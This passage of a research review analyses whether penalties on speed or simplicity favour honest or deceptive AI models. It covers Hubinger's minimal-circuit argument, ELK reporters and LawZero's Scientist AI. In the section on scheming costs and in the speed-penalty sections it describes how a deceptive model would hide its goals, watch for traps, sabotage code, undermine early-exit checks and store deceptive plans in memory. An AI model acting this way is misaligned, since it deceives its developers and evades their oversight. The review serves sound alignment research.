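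The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one if the rule for finding the training goal takes more bits than the simplest goal and the additional routine together. In exchange, it has to rederive the training goal on every task. It wins only if storing the rule costs more than working it out afresh, once the two costs are in the same units. (The inequality printed in the post points the other way, but the argument around it requires this direction.)

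An example with invented numbers shows how much the units matter. Suppose the rule takes 500 bits, the simplest goal and the additional routine together take 50, the honest program needs a million steps per task, and rederiving the training goal takes 10 million more. The deceptive program is 450 bits shorter but takes 11 times as long, for which Levin's measure adds only 3.5 bits. Under a linear penalty, the honest program wins if the penalty is more than about one bit per 22,000 steps.

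The post's author expects storing a fact to incur a smaller total penalty than searching for it, at most reasonable exchange rates between computation time and program length, because a search has to consider several wrong answers first. The author's example is chess programs, whose rules of thumb programmers have steadily improved. A program without a few years of those improvements needs vastly more computation to play as well. This shows that stored knowledge can save a lot of time, but rules of thumb also make a program longer, and the example doesn't establish how many extra bits the saved time justifies.

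One commenter doubts that rederiving the training goal takes much extra time, because a capable planner has to study its surroundings anyway and would learn what its trainers want along the way. The author replies that an honest program could then do the same, storing only the instruction to find out what the environment rewards and do that, with no separate goal of its own. The commenter answers that naming a fixed goal takes fewer words, even in English, than describing the goal of finding out what the environment rewards, but eventually accepts that a deceptive program must be either longer or slower than an honest one. But the prior could still favor a deceptive program that is much shorter and only slightly slower.

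The argument also doesn't apply to a system that learns to fool its cameras because training rewards fooling them. The author agrees with a commenter who raises this point. Such a system has no hidden goal to reason about, so being honest would not save it any time.

### Allowing the least computation that suffices

The post proposes giving a network as little computation time as possible. Trainers would start with a small number of passes through the network for each action. If the network could not do the task well, they would raise the number slightly and continue training, stopping as soon as it could. An honest program should succeed with fewer passes than a simple deceptive one, because the deceptive program has to do everything the honest one does and also rederive the training goal.

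This works only if the limits are closely spaced. If each pass takes 100 steps, an honest program that needs 940 steps for a task and a deceptive one that needs 950 both require ten passes, so the limit doesn't distinguish them. Colognese notes that a smaller network would allow finer limits, but might be unable to learn some tasks no matter how many passes it got.

This kind of limit restricts only the maximum running time. To penalize the average running time, Colognese suggests training a second model to predict how many passes each task needs, or attaching output layers partway through the network and rewarding early answers. A network that was already deceptive might defeat the second method by sabotaging its early answers to get more computation time.

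### Lookup tables and colliding spheres

Time penalties can also make a system generalize badly. Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty on time or circuit depth leads to a lookup table, which stores only the answers to the training examples. Avoiding this requires a prior with a substantial preference for simplicity, which may again disfavor the honest model because its description is longer. Hubinger makes the same objection to Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that a time penalty could favor honest reporters.

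A commenter answers that a lookup table isn't always the fastest option. A circuit that looks up one of a billion entries needs a depth of about 30 because it has to use all 30 bits of the entry's address. If the correct answer is the last bit of the input, a circuit of constant depth can output it. Hubinger replies that the objection assumes the intended function is deeper than the table, which he considers a mild assumption for realistic tasks.

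Hubinger's other example is a box of perfect spheres that bounce around and mostly collide with their near neighbors during training. A simplicity prior favors one general rule for a collision between any two spheres. A speed prior favors checking only nearby pairs, which saves time in training but fails once the spheres start to mix. In defense of the speed prior, Hubinger argues that the fast program would still handle new collisions between neighbors, and would learn the general rule if the training data included enough mixing. Colognese similarly suggests testing for generalization during training. A commenter on that proposal expects most tables that pass such tests to be the same ones with a few more entries.

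Hubinger also cites double descent, a pattern in how networks perform on new data as they get larger. Performance first improves, then declines, and is worst at about the size where the network can just fit all its training examples. Beyond that size, it improves again. If size is a measure of computation, choosing the smallest network that fits the data means choosing about the size that performs worst.

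This objection is weaker if depth is the measure of time. A commenter points out that experiments on double descent usually vary a network's width, which hardly affects how many sequential steps it takes. Hubinger himself gives a counterargument to the objection, that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so trainers could penalize depth heavily without losing much performance. Carlsmith also cites the researcher Rohin Shah's point that current models do not fit all their training data.

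The human brain is some evidence that favoring fast algorithms is compatible with generalizing well. It has a lot of memory but performs long chains of steps slowly, so Hubinger thinks it favors fast algorithms over short ones, and people still generalize well. He doubts that this preference is enough to produce human values, which may depend on many other details of how brains develop. He thinks a stronger preference for speed would probably make AI systems safer but could make them less capable, and he cannot tell whether the tradeoff would be worthwhile.

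### Small circuits that search for other models

The fastest solution to a problem might build something deceptive even if it is never deceptive itself. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent that behaves well only for its own reasons. Intuitively it could not, because if the agent had to reason that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and predict well directly. Proving this is hard because the agent's reasoning might be scrambled, as if by encryption, and no efficient general method can find the smaller circuit inside a scrambled one.

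The intuition has exceptions. To predict an opponent's moves in a game, a circuit may have to contain the opponent, who could play differently in training to mislead it later. Wei Dai adds that evolution gave people goals such as eating tasty food because they lacked the computing power to deduce everything from the goal of leaving descendants. A small circuit might likewise pursue useful subgoals and continue after they stop being useful. Christiano agrees that the intuition applies only to agents that do well in training because they reason that it serves a goal of their own.

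Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that even this kind of deception can occur. His proof rests on two assumptions:

1. There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score first searches for a good policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, and then runs it.
2. For at least one of those tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

The proof combines the tasks into one. Each attempt takes place entirely within one of the original tasks, chosen uniformly at random, with its actions and rewards unchanged. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is therefore its average score on the original ones. The same circuits reach the required score as before, so the smallest of them is unchanged. By assumption, that circuit runs a deceptive policy on one of the original tasks, so it behaves deceptively in part of the combined task.

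As a commenter points out, this proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. It also doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumptions.

Hubinger supports the first assumption by arguing that some tasks require learning, such as classifying an image given a new set of training data. A lookup table might be smallest for a few such tasks, but it grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm takes about the same computation per task however many there are. The second assumption is plausible because finding a faster policy can take more computation than running it saves. Suppose it takes a million steps to find a simple policy and 10,000 to run it, while a faster policy takes a billion steps to find and 100 to run. The simple policy takes far fewer steps in total. If simple policies tend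 to be deceptive, a penalty on the whole circuit's computation could lead to a deceptive policy.

One critic finds the first assumption strange, because a circuit with the right policies already built in would not have to search for them. The reason to expect the smallest circuit to leave out deceptive reasoning is also a reason to expect it to leave out the search. Hubinger replies with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. He argues that for a large enough set of curves, following the slope downhill surely takes a smaller circuit than storing every answer. The critic agrees, but expects good rules of thumb to beat general-purpose learning.

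The result shows that a penalty on a system's computation need not apply to whatever the system builds, but it does not show that any real network meets the two assumptions. A later commenter on Christiano's post finds the counterexample reasonably convincing but does not give up on time penalties. The commenter suggests that if people who check a model's forecasts know why its internal searches should also penalize computation, they can prefer forecasts from such searches, and training would then reward those forecasts. The commenter considers it "totally unclear" whether this could work.

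### The cost of scheming

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning that deception requires into three parts. A deceptive model has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to act against its developers. It may also work against them in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

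Carlsmith considers the first part fairly easy. The second could be much harder if developers keep setting traps, and he compares the model to someone planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into committing crimes. The third part is the most demanding because a saboteur has to act differently from a loyal employee, while a spy who only pretends to be loyal can act just like one. A model can avoid the third part by waiting, but it may then help its developers close off its later opportunities.

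Carlsmith then makes a rough estimate for the first part alone. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the model needs ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, and does nothing else useful in that time, deception uses about 0.1% of its computation. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He finds it strange to expect the smaller percentage to outweigh the larger one, and concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably exceeds the benefit of a simpler goal.

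That conclusion also depends on how many bits each extra step adds to the penalty. Under Levin's measure, going from 10,000 to 10,010 steps adds about 0.0014 bits, so a goal one bit shorter would more than offset it. Under a linear penalty, ten extra steps would cancel a 50-bit saving only if each step added at least five bits. Carlsmith describes a different kind of penalty, in which ten wasted steps matter because the model could have used them to get a higher score. This kind is a better fit for a network with a fixed number of layers, which takes the same time whatever it computes. But such a small loss affects the score only if training is demanding enough, and Carlsmith allows that both percentages could easily be too small to matter.

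Both Carlsmith and Hubinger note that a deceptive model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time, which would further reduce the extra computation that deception requires. If the model stores the conclusion in its parameters, it loses some of the simplicity that favored deception. Training might also preserve the stored conclusion, because it produces good behavior, but remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be deceptive.

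### Models that reason before they answer

Carlsmith's estimate is for a model that answers in a single pass through its layers. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and each word or part of a word requires another pass. If a model needs the equivalent of ten passes to decide to behave well, those ten make up 0.1% of a response that takes 10,000 passes and 0.01% of one that takes 100,000. The decision also stays in the text, so the model can reuse it without working it out again.

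More time to think makes the simple deceptive program more competitive, because its main handicap is the time it takes to rederive the training goal. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger expects continued scaling to favor simplicity over speed for a similar reason, since larger models provide more computation and so let simpler algorithms run for longer. Long reasoning also makes the first assumption of Hubinger's proof more plausible, because a model with enough time can try several methods for solving a problem before it picks one.

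Developers can measure written reasoning and penalize its average length. This would be close to the average-time penalty that Colognese recommends, and companies already have a commercial reason to make models use less computation. Carlsmith also suggests making models plan in writing that people can read. A model might fit ten steps of reasoning into a single pass without writing them down, but looking for traps and keeping a cover story consistent would probably take longer. The model might therefore have to do some of that work where its developers could see it. As Colognese notes, checks for deception during training add to this work, which strengthens the effect of a time penalty.

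Memory that lasts from one task to the next has the opposite effect. If a model can keep notes outside its parameters, it can work out a deceptive plan once and look it up from then on. A plan that took a million steps to devise adds only 100 steps per task when spread over 10,000 tasks, plus the time to read the notes. Because the plan is stored outside the parameters, it adds nothing to the length of the model's description. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concludes that a time penalty may have no real effect on such a model, and recommends that developers avoid this kind of memory.

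## Honest reports and predictions of what people would say

A reporter that imitates people has no goal to hide, so it doesn't need the extra reasoning that slows down a deceptive agent. It gives false answers because it learned to answer as people would, and people are sometimes wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a reporter to answer from what a model has inferred, even about things people cannot check. In Christiano and colleagues' diamond vault example, the aim is to get this kind of reporter, called the direct translator, instead of the one that imitates people, called the human imitator.

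### Two reporters with the same answers

Christiano and colleagues make the two reporters precise by assuming that the AI system and the people who question it both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The system's net might have a variable for what is at each point in the room. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

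The direct translator converts the system's variables into the human's variables. It finds the points that contain diamond and sets the human variable to match. The human imitator takes only the video and the planned actions from the system's net, and infers the rest using the human net.

The training questions come from situations that people fully understand, so both reporters answer them correctly. But if people make systematic mistakes in labeling them, the training score favors the imitator, which reproduces those mistakes. Suppose the translator starts with a 1,000-bit advantage but gives each mistaken label a probability of 1 in 1,024, while the imitator predicts it with near certainty. Each mistake then reduces that advantage by ten bits, so 100 mistakes in a million labels, an error rate of 1 in 10,000, are enough to cancel it.

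Harder training questions can rule out some reporters that predict what people would say, but not all of them. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then supply the correct answers. A reporter that imitates the second person would miss any trick that person overlooked. But a reporter that searches the human net more thoroughly, checking every trick a person could think of, could match the operator's answers. That reporter would still fail when the system uses a trick that depends on physics people don't understand.

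Friedl and colleagues prove two general results about training in which an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce an imitator. Their example is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

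Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so an imitator can arise even without a mismatch in concepts. But a training method with a simplicity prior favors simpler agents, which helps if the honest reporter is simpler than the imitator.

### Which reporter is shorter

The translator seems simpler at first because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the system's terms, while the imitator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. To answer questions about diamonds alone, the translator needs just the definition of a diamond.

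But those definitions get longer the further the system's concepts are from ours. The question "How many people are in the room?" is easy to translate if the system represents the world as solid objects, but the translation gets longer if it uses molecules, then atoms, then quantum fields. The imitator's length stays the same because it depends only on how people reason.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary world that runs on Conway's Game of Life. Its inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each large block. They explain these counts with a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. The AI system models every cell. To report whether a certain object is present, the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the imitator needs only the inhabitants' rules for how objects behave.

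Suppose there are five kinds of object and the inhabitants' rules take 5,000 bits. If each object is a pattern of 100 cells, the translator can store all five in 500 bits and is shorter. If each is an irregular pattern of a million cells, the translator needs about five million bits, and the imitator is shorter by nearly that much. Nobody has measured the two lengths for a real model. The imitator might be shorter than this count implies, because a system that predicts people already models their reasoning, and the imitator could reuse that model.

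One proposed remedy is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator works only with the predictor it was built for, because changing the predictor's internal variables turns the translator's answers into gibberish. An imitator needs only the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor. But an imitator could avoid this penalty by memorizing what the intended predictor looks like and answering nonsense for every other one. This takes few extra bits if the predictor itself has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws does.

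### When a time penalty favors the translator

A penalty on computation time could favor the translator because it can look up the results of hard inference the system has already done. The imitator has to work out separately what a person would conclude.

This advantage disappears if the human inference is easy. The imitator's work then stays constant while the translator's grows with the size of the system's net. Looking up and combining trillions of variables can take longer than imitating a person. The translator has an advantage only if the training questions are so hard that the imitator must keep spending time to improve its answers, and using the system's own results would save that time. Some hard questions don't help the translator, such as those about an encrypted message in the video that neither reporter can decode.

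Christiano and colleagues saw "much more hope" in this approach than in their earlier ones, since someone might find a set of questions that gives the translator a large enough advantage. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger calls the argument "very fragile" because it assumes both that human inference is hard and that the training data are complex enough to require it. The translator also has to save more time per extra bit than any other change to the reporter would. In the example with million-cell patterns, the translator is about five million bits longer, so with a penalty of one bit per million steps, it would have to save about five trillion steps. Raising the penalty reduces the saving required, but a very strong penalty favors a lookup table over both reporters.

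Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing the computation that produced whatever the reporter reads. The translator can answer as soon as the system has worked out that a thief took the diamond, while the imitator has to wait for the finished video. However, what people will believe is sometimes settled before what will happen. Imagine a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will take it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the robber may or may not take it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as the system establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter would be faster than the translator, but wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

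Patterns across many answers might expose an imitator. Suppose a sequence of memory accesses gives the system a 49% chance of tampering with the camera successfully and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. People notice the sequence but don't understand it, and consider each outcome 1% likely. The system predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. Since people think both explanations are equally likely, the imitator reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one explains why the diamond looks safe. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, with no such unexplained correlation.

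A more sophisticated imitator could adjust its answers to hide the correlation. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong, but it might learn that from a model only twice as large as the human one. If the system's net is a trillion times as large as the human net, this is still much faster than translating.

*ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the original problem, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. An imitator can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describing it. Its answers then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents. If the imitator was much simpler and faster than the translator before this change, it still is afterward.

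None of these counterexamples shows that training would produce an imitator in practice. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the system thinks, so they rejected any proposal with a conceivable failure. For practical use, they suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm a person would not have raised is probably not imitating people. This reasoning fails if training rewarded the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

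### One fact behind many reports

There is also an argument that truth should be the simpler explanation of what people say. A single fact can account for many reports, so a model that infers the fact can describe them all more briefly.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and 1,000 reports on each. Every report is accurate with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. Without the facts, a code that treats each report separately needs one bit per report, or 100,000 bits in total. Once the fact is given, a report is much easier to predict, and its average cost in bits is

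−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47.

The 100,000 reports then take about 46,900 bits, and stating the facts takes another 100, for a total of about 47,000 bits and a saving of 53,000. Each fact takes one bit to state and saves about 0.53 bits per report, so two reports are enough to justify including it. A predictor can infer the facts from the agreement among the reports, so nobody needs to supply them.

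This works because the errors are independent. Now suppose people share a false belief about ten of the facts, so that 90% of the reports on each of those ten are wrong. The table compares four ways to encode the reports.

| What the code contains | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Each report separately | 100,000 |
| The true answers, and one accuracy rate for all reports | about 68,100 |
| The true answers, and a list of the ten facts people get wrong | about 47,044 |
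| The generally believed answers | about 47,000 |

"What is generally believed" now compresses the reports as well as "what is true" did before. A code based on truth does almost as well, but needs about 44 extra bits to specify which ten of the 100 facts people get wrong. A simplicity prior would therefore favor the generally believed answers by about 2^44, or 18 trillion, to one. More reports with the same shared errors would not reduce this advantage, since both codes predict them equally well.

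Evidence that does not share people's errors can reverse the result. Suppose an instrument that is right 99% of the time measures each of the 100 facts once. Encoding the readings takes about 8 bits given the true answers, but about 49 bits given only what people believe, because the readings contradict the general belief on about a tenth of the facts. Including the true answers therefore saves about 41 bits on the first set of readings, and a second set is enough to make the code with the true answers shorter overall. (One could predict the second set from the first without mentioning truth, but this amounts to inferring the true answers.) These 200 independent measurements can thus outweigh 100,000 reports, but readings from an instrument calibrated to agree with the general belief would add nothing.

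### Treating claims as events

LawZero relies on this kind of compression in its proposed Scientist AI Predictor, a model that would estimate the probability of statements about the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor's answers to reflect what the evidence supports, even though most of its training text is things people have said.

Their method, contextualization, uses a program to rewrite each claim X before training as "source S asserted X", with the date and place of publication. The rewritten sentence is true even if X is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the society published this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements appear as plain facts.

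The Predictor must then explain why the source claimed X. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden variables that might account for the claim, and one of them must always be "X is true". The Predictor estimates the probability of each variable and learns from how well the variables together explain the data. Users can later ask for the probability that X is true, instead of a prediction of what someone would say about X.

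The record of sources could help with shared errors. If 900 false reports all copy one author, a model with that record can treat them as little more than one report. But people can also reach the same false belief independently, because they have the same misleading experience or the same bias.

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models with the most posterior weight will usually give factual variables a central role. One reason they give is that facts generally cause beliefs, which cause statements, so a model that includes the facts should predict the statements better. Another is that one fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people write about it in different contexts and languages. They also argue that facts have to be consistent with each other, even though people can easily contradict each other, so a false belief that conflicts with well-supported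 facts will need extra explanation.

The last reason is the best answer to the problem of shared errors, because it lets measurements of one thing count as evidence against false beliefs about another. How well this works depends on how closely the facts are connected. A common misconception about a material's melting point soon conflicts with measurements, but one about the motives of a long-dead king might conflict with very little, and a model could explain nearly everything written about him by what people believe.

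Labeling a variable "X is true" doesn't ensure that it represents whether X is true either. It could represent whether people generally believe X. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words name both the hidden fact and the content of the claim, and that learning one shared meaning compresses the data best. A variable with a different hidden meaning would need a longer description, so it would have to explain more of the data to compensate. In the example of 100 facts, however, general belief gives the shorter description until there are enough measurements.

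The paper treats these claims as premises that still need testing. It suggests comparing the model's answers about a fact with its answers about what people say, and checking that answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations of a question. A variable that tracked general belief could pass the consistency checks, so the most informative tests would use questions on which people are known to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished program that does it.

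LawZero's researchers acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor's network might contain information that never appears in the Explainer's sentences, and querying the stated variables would not reveal it. Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI. The second result assumes that training does not favor any one of several equally capable models, so LawZero's approach depends on its prior and stated variables to favor truth where behavior in training does not.

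### Experiments with contradictory text

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether ordinary language models come to prefer correct answers when their training text contradicts itself. In the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the experiment, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

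Krestnikov then measured the probability a network gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with just one wrong solution would be misleading. If wrong answers make up half the text but come in ten equally common forms, such a network gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one even though the network has no bias toward truth.

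With random errors, the largest of these networks, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions a 59.0% share. Comparing each correct solution with only one wrong one would have given 77.6%. Smaller networks scored below 50% on this text, partly because they assigned probability to wrong answers that never appeared in it. With a consistent false rule, no network gave the correct solutions a share above 50%. The largest gave them 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

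A second set of experiments tested larger networks on problems they had not seen in training. It added a condition in which the false answer came from a lookup table of ten adjustments, selected by one visible digit in the problem. The results table gives the share for the correct solution.

| How the training text chose its wrong answers | 418 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
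| At random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Ten adjustments, chosen by a visible digit | 44.7% | 43.7% |

The preference for correct answers therefore disappeared when the networks could learn to predict the errors. In the last condition, the correct answer still got more probability than the false one that the rule selected, but its share fell below 50% because the networks also gave probability to other wrong answers. Krestnikov could not determine whether the networks had shifted toward the false system or had become less confident in the correct answers.

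These results fit the limit on the compression argument, since a consistent error is as easy to predict as the truth. But they do not show that networks prefer the system with the shorter description. Krestnikov tested this by varying the number of constants in a false rule, which changes the rule's length without making its errors random. If networks disfavored longer rules, the share for correct answers should have risen as constants were added. In the 86-million-parameter network, it was 55.6% with one constant, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for truth depends on description length. The 55.6% is also an unexplained exception to the main finding, because a rule with one constant is a consistent false rule.

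Frequency had a much larger effect than truth when the errors were consistent. The networks preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, such as always changing "France" to "Japan". Networks trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

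A network could score 50% even if it had worked out which answer was correct. Half the solutions in the text were wrong, so a perfect predictor of that text would give the wrong ones half the probability. Krestnikov measured the probabilities the networks gave to text, which are what a model needs to imitate people. LawZero's assumption is about a separate variable for whether a claim is true. Testing it would require training a model on attributed claims that share an error and then querying that variable directly.

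## What kind of simplicity trained networks favor

Making a false rule longer did not lead Krestnikov's networks to favor the truth, so they were not simply learning the theory with the fewest bits. Several arguments about deceptive models nevertheless depend on the assumption that training favors short descriptions of some kind. Researchers have measured which functions networks favor, mostly in networks so small that everything they compute can be written down. They found a strong preference for simple patterns in the outputs, but a model with simple outputs need not be a short program or have a simple goal.

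### Drawing networks at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew a small network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so each function is a table of 128 yes-or-no answers. There are 2^128 such tables, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network could represent almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same table twice.

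Some tables came up very often. The probability of the function with rank r, counting from the most common, closely followed the formula

P(r) = 1 / (128 × ln 2 × r).

The most common function therefore accounts for about 1.1% of draws, and the least common should be 39 orders of magnitude rarer. Ten billion draws can reveal only functions with a probability of about 10^(−10) or more, so the experiment covers only about eight of those 39 orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolated from the formula. Changing the distribution of the parameters made very little difference.

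To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each table as a string of 128 bits and applied a score based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces. All the common functions had low scores. The results fit an upper limit from earlier work on algorithmic information,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity score and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. This theory doesn't prove that networks prefer simple functions. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. A simple function can still be rare.

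However, a random network does not usually compute a simple function. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found that the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity hardly changed from one level to the next. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of any one function but doubles the number of functions.

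The training data then rule out nearly all the complex functions. Suppose each function has a weight of exactly 2^(−K), the correct function takes 10 bits, and the training set contains 64 of the 128 answers. A typical complex function matches those 64 answers by chance with probability 2^(−64). Each level of complex functions therefore keeps about 2^(−64) of its weight, while the correct function keeps its full weight of 2^(−10), so it outweighs each level by about 2^54 to 1.

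But a function that matches the correct one on every training input does not depend on luck to fit the training data. Some functions differ from the correct one on exactly one of the 64 inputs outside the training set. If it takes four bits to say that there is an exception and six to say where, each of these functions has 1/1,024 of the correct function's weight, and all 64 together have 1/16. More training on the same inputs would not reduce that fraction. A deceptively aligned model resembles these functions, since its exceptions occur in situations its trainers did not include.

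By this reasoning, the measured preference for simplicity penalizes a deceptive model by the number of bits needed to describe when it misbehaves. But as with the agents in a malign hypothesis, the model's goal might already determine when it misbehaves, so no separate description would be needed. These experiments cannot test this because a table of 128 answers is far too small to contain anything with a goal.

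### Whether training follows the same odds

We can learn about trained networks from random draws only if training tends to find the same functions. Mingard and colleagues compared random draws with training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In principle, one can keep only the random draws that fit the whole training set and count how often each function appears among them. This gives a Bayesian posterior, with the random draws as the prior. Across many data sets and types of network, ordinary training found functions with approximately the same frequencies.

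The 2023 paper, revised in a later version in 2025, tested whether the preference for simplicity causes networks to generalize well. This is hard to test because most networks keep about the same preference however they are changed. Mingard and colleagues found an exception in networks with the tanh activation function, where a wider spread of initial parameters weakens the preference. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 answers, with 1,000 random starts for each target function, and tested them on the other 64.

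The networks did well on simple targets when the spread was narrow, but much worse when it was eight times as wide, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. By the 2018 formula, the most common function in an ordinary network is more than 10^36 times as probable as the average one. A factor of 10^25 can still be too small because there are so many complex functions. A learner with no preference, which picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training set, did no better than chance.

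Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the prior weight at each level of complexity by the probability that the best functions at that level would fit a random training set. The predictions captured the main trends for both kinds of network and for targets of different complexity.

These results support Belrose and Pope's objection to the counting argument, because the learner with no preference chooses exactly as that argument assumes and learns nothing. They also bear on Carlsmith and Hubinger's disagreement about how much a 50-bit saving matters. In the measured law, each extra bit halves the probability, and a law of that form would make such a saving matter. Carlsmith accepts that work like Mingard's may show a bias toward simplicity that exists before training has rewarded anything.

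However, the bits in the measured law describe a table of outputs, whereas Hubinger's bits describe a goal inside a model. Two models with different goals that give the same answer to every possible input have the same table and therefore the same score. If their answers differ only on rare inputs, the difference in score depends on how complicated those answers make each table, and a goal with a short description could produce complicated answers. The experiments therefore support the exponential rule but don't show that it applies to goals.

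It is also unclear how far the results extend to large models. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs, and again found that networks with a weaker preference for simplicity performed worse. But these networks were too big for the full calculation. They suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

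By 2026, the basic finding had held up, but researchers disagreed about what it means. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that common architectures and initialization methods repeatedly show a strong skew toward simple functions. If the target is simple, a few random draws of the parameters would be enough to fit the training data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites 2025 work that designed activation functions to make a network prefer complex functions. The preference for simplicity is therefore a property of particular designs. Sterkenburg argues this too, holding that the assumptions behind successful learning lie in the prior and that no theory of universal induction justifies them.

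A preference for simplicity also helps only if the data are simple in the same sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* notes that the preference will probably worsen predictions on data that are closer to random.

### Short programs that networks find hard

Researchers measure simplicity in several ways, which usually agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also tracked the size of the smallest logical formula for it and how rarely changing one input changes the output. Other researchers measure frequency, meaning how rapidly a function's output rises and falls as its input changes, and find that networks learn the slow variations first. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes a measure based on the degree of a polynomial that represents the network, partly because description length, though universal in principle, is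 hard to measure for a trained network.

Parity functions show that these measures can differ greatly from program length. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its chosen inputs are 1. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the function uses ten. Specifying which ten takes about 44 bits, and the rule is a short line of code. But changing any one of the ten always changes the output, so the function is as sensitive as possible to the inputs it uses. On random inputs, knowing nine of the ten doesn't help predict the output.

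Gradient descent has trouble with parity because it improves a network in small steps, and a network that has found only some of the relevant inputs predicts no better than one that has found none. *Sometimes less is more* identifies this lack of useful partial solutions as the main obstacle. It also describes research finding that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, prefer simple functions so strongly that they can fail to learn the correct rule from data sets constructed with some wrong labels.

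A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find a function, which weakens Hubinger's premise that training favors the simplest of the models that perform equally well. If deception helped a model only once it had a long-term goal, knowledge of its own training and the ability to plan, deception might be as hard to learn as parity. But a capable model may acquire that knowledge and ability because they are useful for other things, as Hubinger expects. It would then need only a small change to its goal to become deceptive.

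A Lempel–Ziv score can also count the output of a short program as complex, because the output may have no visible pattern if the program runs for a very long time. Christiano's universes full of agents are programs of this kind. The measurements therefore give no reason to think that a trained network contains such programs, and they don't affect the argument about the universal prior.

### From parameters to bits

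Some theorists have tried to connect the functions a network tends to learn to program length through volume, the share of all parameter settings that compute a given function. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters of 10 bits each. If a function depends on the exact value of every parameter, only one setting in 2^10,000 computes it. If it depends on just 100 parameters and the others can take any value, at least one setting in 2^1,000 computes it. Describing this second function takes at most 1,000 bits, because the description can leave out the other 900 parameters.

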